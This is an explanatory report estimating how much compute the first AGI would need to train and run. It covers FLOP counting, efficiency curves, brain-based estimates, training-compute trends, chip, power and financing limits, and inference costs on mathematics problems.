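# How much compute the first AGI systems would use, and how efficient they would be

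## What does the claim say, and in what units is it measured?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work of human experts. Developers train today's AI systems by running a large program over large amounts of data and adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, until it performs well. Training a system and using it afterward both take computation, or "compute". The amount of compute the first AGI takes will affect who can build it and when, and how efficiently it uses that compute will affect how much better AI could become on existing hardware.

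People disagree about what counts as AGI, and some already apply the term to the best models of 2026. Under the definition above, a model that excels at mathematics and programming but cannot take over most of an engineer's or a lawyer's desk work is not AGI.

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by the AI research organisation Forethought, uses a narrower milestone than AGI called ASARA ("AI Systems for AI R&D Automation"), meaning AI that can fully automate AI research. Forethought imagines a company that replaces every human researcher with thirty AI workers of equal ability, each of which thinks thirty times as fast. Such a system might still be poor at work outside AI research, so ASARA could come before AGI, and an estimate of the compute for one is only a rough guide to the other.

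### The argument

The claim that the first AGI will be inefficient rests on three premises:

1. Developers will first reach AGI at a scale of compute above that of earlier systems.
2. Developers learn to use a scale of compute well partly by working at it.
3. Developers will have had little time to work at AGI's scale when the first AGI appears.

If all three hold, the first AGI will fall short of what its compute could support.

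People expect greater scale largely because training compute has been growing. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) cites an estimate that the training compute of leading models grows 4.5-fold a year, which would make it about ninety times larger after three years. But the newest model is not always the largest. GPT-5 used less training compute than the earlier GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, partly because OpenAI got better returns from the later stages of training than from a bigger initial run. Some people expect AGI to come from a better algorithm at a scale developers already use, in which case the argument, which assumes greater scale, would not apply.

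Forethought suggests that some algorithms may only work on very large amounts of hardware, so nobody could have developed them before that hardware existed. Each new scale may therefore make new easy improvements available, which researchers learn by working at that scale.

The premise about time needs separate support because it does not follow from the other two. Suppose compute grew for a few more years, then levelled off while algorithms kept improving. AGI might then arrive at a scale well above today's, but after developers had already worked at that scale for years.

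The claim worth arguing about is that systems at AGI's scale will fall further short of what their hardware allows than systems at scales developers know well, and that more work on the same chips would recover a good part of the shortfall. The weaker claim, that AGI systems will fall short at all, is close to trivial, since no system gets everything possible out of its hardware.

### Counting computation

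The basic unit is the FLOP, or floating point operation, which is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two decimal numbers. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. The quantities are so large that authors usually write them as powers of ten, so 1e24 is a 1 followed by 24 zeros. An "order of magnitude" is a factor of ten.

FLOP measures an amount of work, and FLOP/s measures the rate at which it is done. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) gives an example that uses both. ResNet-152, a program that sorts images into categories, took about 1e19 FLOP to train and takes about 1e10 FLOP to classify one image. A V100, a chip that cost about $10,000 in 2020, performs up to 1e14 FLOP/s. At full speed, one V100 would take 100,000 seconds, a little over a day, to train ResNet-152 and a ten-thousandth of a second to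 classify an image.

Training compute is the total FLOP used to produce a model. For a language model, it covers pre-training, in which the model learns to predict large bodies of text, and post-training, which includes rewarding the model for successful attempts at a task (reinforcement learning). According to Epoch AI, pre-training took about 100 times as much compute as post-training for most language models until late 2024, when "reasoning models" made larger post-training runs worthwhile. Inference compute is the compute used to run the finished model.

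A rule of thumb connects both quantities to the size of a language model. The model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Many large models use only some of their parameters, called active parameters, for any one token. Each active parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, so running the model takes about 2 FLOP × active parameters per token. In training, the computer must also work out how to change each parameter, which takes about another 4 FLOP per active parameter per token. Training therefore takes about 6 FLOP × active parameters × training tokens in total.

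Training a model with 100 billion parameters, all active, on 2 trillion tokens takes 6 × 1e11 × 2e12, or 1.2e24 FLOP. Generating each token then takes 2e11 FLOP, so a thousand-token answer takes 2e14. The training run therefore uses as much compute as six billion such answers. The rule omits some computation that grows with the length of the text, but it is accurate enough for comparisons across orders of magnitude.

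FLOP counts leave out the work of storing and moving information, which Carlsmith points out often limits AI programs in practice more than arithmetic does. Chip makers' figures for FLOP/s also need care. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) observes that they vary with the precision of the numbers and the conditions under which the maker reports peak speed. It also distinguishes this peak from the throughput a model achieves, which is lower whenever chips wait for data. Physical compute means the operations that chips carry out, so it excludes idle time.

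### Capability as a curve

Two models trained with the same physical compute can differ greatly in ability because one uses better methods. Researchers often count this improvement as extra compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines effective compute as training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain from better software, where software includes data as well as algorithms. If new methods need only a tenth of the compute to match the ability that older methods reached, a run of 1e25 physical FLOP counts as 1e26 effective FLOP. An effective compute figure is therefore meaningful only relative to a stated earlier method.

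*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) distinguishes how many FLOP a dollar buys from how much performance each FLOP yields. Cheaper chips improve the first, but only the second raises effective compute when physical compute stays fixed. The paper cites an estimate that the second improves about threefold a year. At that rate, a model that needed 10,000 H100 chips (a widely used Nvidia AI chip) in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 in 2024.

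The efficiency frontier is the best capability obtainable with each amount of training compute, using the methods known at a given date. It is plotted as a curve, with compute on the horizontal axis, where each step is a factor of ten, and capability on the vertical axis. Better methods shift the curve, and the shift can be described as a downward gain (the same capability for less compute) or an upward gain (more capability for the same compute). "Downward" refers to the amount of compute, so a downward gain moves the curve left on the graph.

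Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put numbers on both. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale, on which the original GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. They then described the relation to compute with a straight line:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here ln is the natural logarithm, k measures how much capability extra compute adds, and b is the quality of the methods. When b rises, capability rises by the same amount at every scale, which is the upward gain. The downward gain is the ratio of the old method's compute to the new method's at equal capability, which is exp(rise in b ÷ k).

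In one of Ho and colleagues' fits, k is 0.22 and b rises by 0.27 a year, which means the same capability takes roughly 3.5 times less compute each year. With that k, ten times more compute adds about 0.5 points, half the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. A method that cuts the compute needed for an existing capability by 90% would therefore add about 0.5 points if a developer used the saved compute for a better model instead. Ho and colleagues warn that this fit probably overstates k, because the newer models in it use better methods as well as more compute. They also compared models directly and found a median downward gain of about tenfold a year, ranging from 2 to 400, and a median upward gain of 0.4 points a year. They consider those direct figures quite unreliable.

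A new method's compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which it cuts the compute needed to match an old method. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) writes this gain as a function f(C), where the new method needs compute C/f(C) to match the old method at compute C. If f(C) is constant, the two methods' scaling curves run parallel. A gain that changes with C is called scale-dependent. If it grows with C, the curves spread apart at higher compute, and a small experiment understates the gain in a large training run.

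A downward gain can also come without an upward gain. In distillation, developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early case that Epoch AI describes, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. But distillation requires a larger model that somebody has already trained. If nobody has trained a model with more than 1e25 FLOP, distillation can reduce the compute needed for existing capabilities without letting anyone reach new ones with 1e25 FLOP.

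The effective limit is another curve, above the known frontier, that marks the best capability any method could get from each amount of compute, including methods nobody has found. Such a limit must exist, since, as Forethought notes, no software will ever make a basic calculator perform like a top human expert, but it is much harder to say where the limit lies. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) expresses the distance to it in orders of magnitude of effective compute.

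The first AGI could fall short of either curve. A gap to the known frontier means its developers used existing methods poorly, perhaps because they had never tuned them for so large a run. The gap to the effective limit is larger because it also includes the gains from every undiscovered method. Lack of practice can explain only part of it, because some discoveries would have taken decades however long developers had worked at that scale.

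### The human brain as a yardstick

The human brain already does the cognitive work of human experts, so researchers often compare AI systems with it. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts for his 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. His summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), explains his main method, which is to count signals between brain cells. The brain has roughly 1e14 to 1e15 synapses, the connections through which neurons signal to each other. Each neuron fires about 0.1 to 1 times a second, so 1e13 to 1e15 signals pass through synapses per second. If modeling the effect of each signal takes 1 to 100 FLOP, the total is 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s.

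Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 1e15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software, and less than 10% likely that more than 1e21 FLOP/s is needed. A thirty-year-old has lived for about 1e9 seconds, so at 1e15 FLOP/s, a human's learning up to that age would take about 1e24 FLOP, the total that Forethought also uses.

Any error in the brain's rate carries straight through to this total:

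| Basis of the estimate | Operations per second | Total over 1e9 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Signals through synapses | 1e13 to 1e17 | 1e22 to 1e26 |
| Scaling up from a simple model of the retina | 1e12 to 1e15 | 1e21 to 1e24 |
| Scaling up from neural-network models of the retina | 1e16 to 1e20 | 1e25 to 1e29 |
| Upper bound from the brain's energy use | about 2e22 | about 2e31 |

The retina figures depend on how one scales up from a thin layer of tissue in the eye to the whole brain, and Carlsmith gives them less weight. The energy bound is an upper limit based on the minimum energy that physics requires to erase information, and the brain may operate far below this limit. Estimates for simulating a brain reach even higher. Those by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, which Carlsmith reviews, range from 1e15 FLOP/s for a coarse model of groups of neurons to 1e43 FLOP/s for one that tracks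 single molecules. Simulating a brain in that detail is a different task from matching what it can do.

Older estimates based on synapses mostly fall between 1e12 and 1e17, but their rough agreement is weak evidence that they are right. Carlsmith points out that they share one basic approach, so if that approach is wrong, none of them is a good guide. His own figures describe an amount of compute that would be enough, which may be more than the minimum. He compares the exercise to counting the bricks in an old bridge to learn how many are enough to build one.

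The lifetime total also simplifies by counting everything the brain does in thirty years, including sleep, as learning. It leaves out whatever evolution built into the brain before birth.

Under the central estimate of the brain's compute, a human's learning takes about as much compute as the 100-billion-parameter training run worked out above, or a ten-thousandth of the 1e28 FLOP that Forethought assumes for ASARA. If the brain needed 1e21 FLOP/s, the lifetime total would be 1e30 FLOP, and ASARA, at 1e28 FLOP, would learn with a hundredth of the compute a person uses.

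## How much compute would it take to train the first AGI?

Forethought's figure of 1e28 FLOP for training ASARA is an assumption, because the system doesn't exist yet and its training compute can't be measured. Forecasters start from the training compute of existing models, project its growth, and then guess how much AGI would take. They have data for the first two steps but very little for the third.

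### The record of training compute

| Model | Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Increase over the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | about 1e21 | |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | about 2.1e25 | about 21,000-fold |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | about 5e26 | about 24-fold |

The GPT-2 figure follows from Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, which puts 1e27 FLOP at a million times GPT-2's training compute. The GPT-4 figure comes from Epoch AI. xAI's Grok 4 had the largest training run known to Epoch AI.

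Training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or roughly 10,000-fold in all, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). The 90% confidence interval for the annual rate is fourfold to sixfold. Growth from GPT-4 to Grok 4 was just under fourfold a year.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) warns that data on closed models after early 2025 are limited, and in mid-2026 Epoch AI still had no figure above Grok 4's for any closed model from 2026. Companies occasionally disclose some details. For example, Anthropic told the writer Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 1e26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, according to a note by Mollick that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes. Where developers disclose too little, Epoch AI has looked for models that score as well on tests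 as models known to exceed 1e25 FLOP. This method becomes less reliable as software improves, because a newer model can get the same score with less compute.

OpenAI called the training of GPT-6 Astra, its leading model of September 2026, its largest training run yet, on more than 100,000 chips in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said they were Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, would not discuss the model's internal details in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*.

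Those facts allow a rough calculation. A Grace Blackwell chip performs up to about 5e15 FLOP/s on 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format that speeds up training. If 100,000 of them ran for three months (about 7.9e6 seconds) at 40% of their peak speed, they would perform:

100,000 × 5e15 × 0.4 × 7.9e6 ≈ 1.6e27 FLOP

That is about three times Grok 4's compute. With 16-bit numbers, the total would be half as large. OpenAI has not disclosed the length of the run, the numerical precision or the share of peak speed achieved, so the true figure could be several times higher or lower. M.G. Siegler quotes OpenAI's Aidan Clark as saying that the chip count refers to pre-training, so reinforcement learning would add to the total.

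### Why the first AGI would probably be a large run

Suppose AGI requires a fixed amount of effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by software efficiency. A developer with a smaller training run needs more efficient software to reach that threshold, and such software takes time to develop. If software efficiency triples every year, a developer whose runs are a tenth the size of the leader's will reach the threshold about 2.1 years after the leader. The first AGI should therefore come from one of the largest training runs of its time.

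Growing budgets also make it more likely that the first AGI would be trained with a large amount of compute. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). A company that could train AGI now would have little reason to wait until it could do so cheaply, because its rivals would be close behind.

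Competition can also favor a smaller run that finishes sooner, which Epoch AI thinks is partly why GPT-5 used less compute than its predecessor. The reasoning also depends on leading developers having similar software, because a developer with a much better algorithm could win with a smaller run.

An example shows how much of the growth would come from hardware. Suppose AGI needs 10,000 times the effective compute of today's best model, physical compute grows fivefold a year, and software efficiency grows threefold. Effective compute then grows 15-fold a year, and the time to the threshold is:

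ln(10,000) ÷ ln(15) ≈ 3.4 years

In that time physical compute grows about 240-fold and software improves about 42-fold. Other growth rates change both the date and the size of the run:

| Physical compute, growth per year | Software, growth per year | Years to threshold | Physical compute at threshold | Software at threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5× | 2× | 4.0 | 625× | 16× |
| 5× | 3× | 3.4 | 240× | 42× |
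| 5× | 6× | 2.7 | 78× | 128× |
| 2.5× | 3× | 4.6 | 66× | 152× |
| 1.5× | 3× | 6.1 | 12× | 835× |
| none | 3× | 8.4 | 1× | 10,000× |

The software rates of 2 to 6 cover Epoch AI's range for algorithmic progress. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. Chip performance per dollar grows about 1.5-fold a year, so the row for that rate shows what a developer with a fixed budget could expect.

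Faster software progress would bring AGI sooner and reduce the physical compute used to train it. But even on a fixed budget, the first AGI would use twelve times the physical compute of today's best model. The requirement of 10,000 is arbitrary, and it affects these estimates as much as the growth rates do. At the original rates, a requirement of 100 would take 1.7 years to reach and use 15 times the physical compute of today's best model, while a requirement of one million would take 5.1 years and use about 3,700 times as much as today's best model.

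The example also treats software progress as smooth. A single new algorithm could deliver most of the 10,000-fold gain at once, and AGI might then need no more training compute than today's models.

### The published estimates

Forethought chose its estimate of 1e28 FLOP for training ASARA so that it could compare that training with human learning. The estimate is about 20 times Grok 4's training compute and applies to a narrower milestone than AGI.

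In March 2025, Forethought used 1e29 FLOP for a future model it called GPT-6, which it assumed would exceed GPT-4 by as much as GPT-4 had exceeded GPT-2. With the figures in the table of past models, the same step gives 2.1e25 × 21,000, or about 4e29 FLOP, which is about four times Forethought's figure. Forethought used its figure as a starting point for asking how much further AI could improve, not as an estimate for AGI.

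The real GPT-6 was trained with far less than 1e29 FLOP. Even at full theoretical speed, 100,000 Grace Blackwell chips would need more than six years to perform that many operations. The extrapolation may still describe some later model, but it gives no reason to think that model would be AGI.

Brockman has said he personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI. If Astra counts, the first AGI took something like 1e27 FLOP to train. But Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a November 2026 test in which a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, attempted real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, as did Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and four other models. None of them met the standard Epoch AI sets for employees.

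Two older forecasts first estimated how much compute was required, then projected when developers could afford it. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors", written for Open Philanthropy, compared training a transformative AI system with computation in nature. Her lowest anchor was the computation in one human lifetime, about 1e24 FLOP, and her highest was the computation in all nervous systems over the course of evolution, about 1e41 FLOP. Her estimates for training a neural network about as powerful as a brain fell between the two. Cotra divided her probabilities among these anchors and projected when changes in spending, chip prices and algorithms would make each one affordable.

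Tom Davidson's 2023 compute-centric model took the compute needed to train AGI as an input, with a central value of 1e36 FLOP. It simulated how investment and chip research would increase the available compute, and how AI would speed up the process by automating part of the research.

Cotra and Davidson stated their requirements in terms of 2020 methods, so their figures aren't directly comparable to Forethought's 1e28 FLOP of physical compute. If software has improved threefold a year since 2020, Davidson's 1e36 FLOP would be equivalent to about 1.4e33 with 2026 methods, which is still nearly a million times the rough figure for Astra. If compute grows fivefold and software improves threefold each year, developers would close that gap in about five years, and the final training run would use about 5e30 FLOP of physical compute. Davidson's requirement therefore implies that training the first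 AGI would take much more compute than either of Forethought's numbers.

In February 2026 the blog *Astral Codex Ten* compared Cotra's and Davidson's assumed growth rates with newer estimates, including Epoch AI's, which it treated as close to the real answer. Cotra expected algorithmic progress to halve the compute needed for a task every two to three years, whereas the newer estimate of a threefold annual gain halves it in under eight months. Such comparisons can correct the projected dates but cannot test the estimate of how much compute AGI requires, which remains as uncertain as it was in 2020.

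### When the trend would reach 1e28 and 1e29 FLOP

Grok 4, released in July 2025, was trained with 5e26 FLOP. Reaching 1e28 FLOP would require 20 times as much compute, and reaching 1e29 would require 200 times as much. If training compute grows fivefold per year, these increases would take about 1.9 years (ln(20) ÷ ln(5)) and 3.3 years (ln(200) ÷ ln(5)).

| Growth per year | 1e28 FLOP | 1e29 FLOP |
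|---|---|---|
| 6× | March 2027 | June 2028 |
| 5× | May 2027 | October 2028 |
| 4× | September 2027 | May 2029 |
| 2.5× | October 2028 | April 2031 |

If we start instead from 1.6e27 FLOP for Astra in September 2026, fivefold annual growth reaches 1e28 FLOP around October 2027 and 1e29 around March 2029. Growth is so fast that the two starting points give dates only about five months apart. A twofold error in a model's compute also shifts the dates by about five months.

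### Limits on the length of a run

Longer training runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, but Epoch AI expects runs to stop getting longer around 2027. Training time has grown 1.4-fold a year, and runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense.

A developer who wants a model by a certain date can train for longer by starting earlier, but must then commit to older chips and algorithms. Chips improve about 1.35-fold a year per dollar and algorithms about threefold, so starting a year earlier reduces what each day of training achieves on the same chip budget by a factor of about 4.05. The best training length T, in years, maximizes T ÷ 4.05^T. This length is 1 ÷ ln(4.05), or about 0.71 years, which matches Epoch AI's estimate of 8.6 months.

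Epoch AI's central estimate for reaching this limit is May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. After that, growth would slow from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year unless developers added chips faster. That would push the date for 1e29 FLOP from October 2028 to about March 2029.

### Chips and power

The chips for a 1e28 FLOP run already exist. Epoch AI measures data centers by the number of H100 chips that would give the same computing power, and an H100 performs about 2e15 FLOP/s on 8-bit numbers. The largest known data center, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. At 40% of peak speed, it could complete the run in a little over three months with 8-bit numbers, or twice as long with 16-bit numbers. Huang has mentioned plans to bring 400,000 GPUs online after Astra. At the speed per GPU assumed for Astra, they would reach 1e28 FLOP in about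 five months.

A training run of 1e29 FLOP would take about 5.3 million H100-equivalents for nine months. Meta's Hyperion site, one of the largest that companies have planned, should have 3.7 million by January 2028. Epoch AI, in a collection of posts headed *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, expected no data center meaningfully larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. A developer aiming for 1e29 FLOP in 2028 would probably have to train across several sites connected by fast links.

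The world's supply of AI chips would allow the 1e29 run. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation at the end of 2025. The stock roughly tripled that year. If it kept tripling annually, it would exceed 100 million by the end of 2027, and the run would use less than a twentieth of it. Production can also rise quickly. Epoch AI found that Broadcom doubled its shipments of Google's TPU chips between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents, which is more than Colossus 2 holds.

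Power is a tighter constraint. Colossus 2 runs 1.5 million H100-equivalents on roughly a gigawatt, so 5.3 million would draw about 3.5 gigawatts, or somewhat less with newer chips. OpenAI had 0.2 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. It forecasts low double-digit gigawatts for 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, the run would use nearly a third of OpenAI's power for most of a year.

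That would be a large commitment for a company that also has to serve its users. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025, according to Epoch AI, and in 2024 most of its research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. A company could still make the commitment if it expected enough revenue from the model.

Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build, so companies must already be building the sites for a run that starts in early 2028. Much of the available power is also spread across smaller sites. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes five sites under development for Anthropic with a combined 1.43 gigawatts, the largest of which has 0.43 gigawatts. The developers of these sites provide grid connections and permits that a single company would take much longer to obtain.

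### Money

OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025, when its fleet averaged perhaps 900,000 H100-equivalents, so each H100-equivalent cost about $18,000 for the year. A training run of 1e28 FLOP takes about 400,000 H100-equivalent-years in 8-bit arithmetic. At that price it would cost about $7 billion, a seventh of OpenAI's 2026 compute budget.

At the same price, 1e29 FLOP would cost about $70 billion. If the price of compute fell as fast as chip performance per dollar has been rising, the cost would fall to about $21 billion by 2028. But rental prices may not fall that fast, since tight supply raised the hourly price of AI chips by about 30% in early 2026. These figures cover only the final training run, not the experiments and failed attempts before it.

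Buying the hardware takes far more money up front than renting it for the months of training, but the buyer still has the chips afterward. Epoch AI calculated that a national project spending $244 billion a year for three years, about the share of the economy that NASA received at the peak of the Apollo program, could carry out a 100-day training run of about 1.2e29 FLOP.

Companies have so far raised money for large buildouts instead of paying for them from current profits. Anthropic had less than $9 billion in annual revenue when it announced a $50 billion program in November 2025. Investors then committed $34.5 billion in debt for more than a gigawatt of TPU chips and lent about $15.2 billion for the data centers. Broadcom agreed to cover part of the losses on $30 billion of the chip debt if Anthropic stopped paying. The other $4.5 billion has no such protection and carries a higher interest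 rate. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth.

An article in The Information reaches the opposite conclusion, that capital is the primary bottleneck. It cites Huang's estimate that a gigawatt can cost up to $50 billion and a McKinsey projection that demand could reach 156 gigawatts by 2030, at a total investment of nearly $7 trillion. This objection applies most strongly to the industry's plans for the whole decade. A single run of 1e28 or 1e29 FLOP needs a small part of this capacity, and Anthropic's loans show that lenders will finance projects of the necessary size.

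The trend becomes much harder to sustain after about 2028. Training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year, and at that rate the cost of a run would rise from $21 billion in 2028 to $900 billion in 2031. Leading developers have also been able to grow faster than the chip industry because they started with a small share of its output. OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15% to 20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if their compute quadruples each year while the world's triples, a 20% share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five.

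Once their share of total production can't rise any further, they can grow only as fast as production does. To keep quadrupling their compute, the industry would then have to more than double its capital spending every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI starts to accelerate economic growth dramatically.

If growth in training compute slows, developers will have more time at each scale. At fivefold annual growth, compute increases tenfold every 1.4 years. At 2.5-fold growth, the same increase takes 2.5 years, and on a fixed budget with steadily improving chips it takes almost six. If AGI needs only 1e28 FLOP, it could arrive while compute is still growing at close to its recent pace. If it needs 5e30, as Davidson's requirement implies, growth may have slowed by then, giving developers several years of practice at nearby scales.

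## How much compute would it take to run the first AGI?

Training happens once, but the finished model uses compute for as long as it is in use. How much it uses depends on how many active parameters it has, how many tokens it produces per second, how long it reasons, and how many attempts or agents run in parallel.

### Calculating running compute

At 2 FLOP per active parameter per token, a model with 200 billion active parameters that produces 50 tokens a second uses:

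2 × 2e11 × 50 = 2e13 FLOP/s

A single copy running at 2e13 FLOP/s uses a fiftieth of Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain, 1e15 FLOP/s. If the system makes 100 attempts at a problem in parallel, or divides a project among 100 agents, it uses 2e15 FLOP/s, twice the brain estimate.

Longer reasoning raises the total for each task:

FLOP per task = 2 × active parameters × tokens per attempt × number of attempts

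For the same model, an attempt of 10,000 tokens takes 4e15 FLOP and a little over three minutes. An attempt of a million tokens takes 4e17 FLOP and about five and a half hours. To get the answer sooner, a user would have to generate tokens faster or run more agents, and both raise the FLOP/s.

Long tasks can use many tokens. METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, allowed OpenAI's o3 model about 16 million tokens per task, counting both input and output. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), from Oxford University's AI governance group AIGI, reports this figure. With that allowance, o3 succeeded half the time on tasks that take people about an hour and a half. OpenAI has not disclosed o3's size, but a model with 200 billion active parameters would use about 6.4e18 FLOP to process 16 million tokens. A brain running at 1e15 FLOP/s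 uses a similar amount, 5.4e18 FLOP, in an hour and a half. If o3 wrote only about a million tokens, which AIGI considers a reasonable guess, writing them would have taken 4e17 FLOP at that model size.

The formula omits attention, the step in which a language model compares each new token with the tokens before it, which takes more computation as the text gets longer. In a standard design with 100 layers, each 10,000 numbers wide, comparing a new token with 100,000 earlier ones takes about as much computation as the 200 billion parameters do. With a million earlier tokens, it takes about ten times as much. Some newer designs save compute by comparing each token with only part of the earlier text.

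Memory also limits speed, because a chip has to read the active parameters from memory to produce a token. At one byte each, 200 billion parameters fill 200 gigabytes. Reading them 50 times a second requires 10 terabytes a second, about three times what an H100's memory can deliver. Operators therefore spread the model over several chips and produce tokens for many users at once, so one read serves them all.

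Even so, much of the arithmetic capacity goes unused. *Counting AGIs*, a post written for a BlueDot Impact course, cites the writer Benjamin Todd's suggestion that an H100 running a language model reaches only about 15% of its theoretical limit. At that rate, the computing power of one H100 would support about 15 copies of the example model instead of 100. Hardware also sits idle while agents wait for a program to finish or a person to reply, and operators need spare chips for busy hours.

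### Why new capabilities tend to be expensive at first

A model can often solve harder problems if it reasons for longer or tries more times. A weaker model can therefore usually do a task with a lot of compute before any model can do it with little, and a developer racing to be first has good reason to use that much. Davidson made this argument about AGI in a footnote to his 2023 report, which *Counting AGIs* quotes. He expected the first AGI workforce to be smaller than the human one because each AI worker would need so much compute.

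Suppose a model solves a certain problem on 1% of its attempts. With 100 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. A better model that succeeds half the time has a 75% chance after two attempts. If each attempt uses the same amount of compute, the better model needs about one-fiftieth as much compute per success.

Extra attempts help most when someone can tell a right answer from a wrong one. Software can check a formal mathematical proof, but nobody has an equally reliable test for legal advice or a business plan. A weak model is therefore less likely to reach AGI through repeated attempts alone than to prove a new theorem that way.

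Longer reasoning has probably contributed more to recent progress than repetition has. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, the philosopher Toby Ord compared Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had learned to reason through reinforcement learning, with an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. He assumed that Anthropic had built the newer model from the older one.

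Ord plotted Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores against the number of tokens it used and drew a trend line. He used the line to estimate how well it would score with as few tokens as the older model. He attributed any lead that remained to better use of each token, and the rest of the improvement to longer reasoning.

| Test | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
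|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition mathematics) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science questions) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (harder competition mathematics) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

Achieving the full gain on MATH took up to 30 times as many tokens, and so about 30 times as much compute per answer. On GPQA Diamond, it took more than ten times as many tokens.

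Ord's percentages come from a single pair of models. The 92% also depends on a straight trend line, which cannot continue past a score of 100%, but longer reasoning still accounted for by far the larger share of the gain when Ord used a curve that levels off. Researchers at Epoch AI had earlier attributed only about half of the gain to longer reasoning. They compared the older model to Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its separate reasoning step turned off, but Ord points out that Claude still wrote about twice as much as the older model in that setting.

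Developers could avoid these running costs if more reinforcement learning gave their models the same abilities. In a follow-up, Ord examined two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) recounts that 100 times more running compute raised o1's score on a mathematics test from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At those rates, a developer would need 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to match the effect of 100 times more running compute.

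Reinforcement learning may need this much compute because each attempt teaches the model so little. AIGI estimates that each token in pre-training provides about 3 bits of information for most of the run. A reward that only marks success or failure provides at most one bit per attempt, and an attempt can run from 10,000 tokens to more than a million. But AIGI notes that some bits are worth far more than others and that developers can reward partial success.

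Epoch AI agrees with Ord that the gains come largely with longer outputs, but considers the 10,000-fold figure unreliable because it comes from a few data points on charts with no numbers on their compute axes, and because better training methods can change the result. In one study it cites, scores rose more than twice as fast with one reinforcement learning method as with another. Reinforcement learning also lets models do some tasks that they could not do before with any amount of running compute. Epoch AI expects high running costs to be temporary, since the cost of reaching a given level of ability has been falling very roughly five- to tenfold a year.

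Ord's analysis and Epoch AI's reply don't conflict about the first AGI, because its running costs could be very high when it first works and then fall quickly.

### What it cost to solve new mathematics problems

Epoch AI has published unusually complete cost figures for work at the limit of what AI can do. Its *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test of 68 problems posed or popularized by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. The AI had to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language whose proofs software can check. Five models each had one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours of working time.

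GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, one for $218 in 15 hours and the other for $247 in 16 hours. The other four models solved none. Astra's whole run cost about $20,000, or $10,000 per solved problem, because nearly all of the money went to failed attempts.

Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, many with larger budgets. It solved five of the 68 problems across all attempts, which cost more than $220,000 in total. The extra $200,000 therefore bought three more solutions, at about $67,000 each. Every successful attempt on those three problems cost between $363 and $1,384, so the original $300 limit would have stopped each one before it finished.

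These costs may overstate what it took to find the mathematical arguments. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) note in *FrontierMath Erdős* that a model may find a correct argument but exhaust its budget while translating it into Lean. For an earlier Erdős problem, an 18-page proof became 1.2 million lines of Lean code, mainly because the code had to include a proof of a known result that Lean's library lacked.

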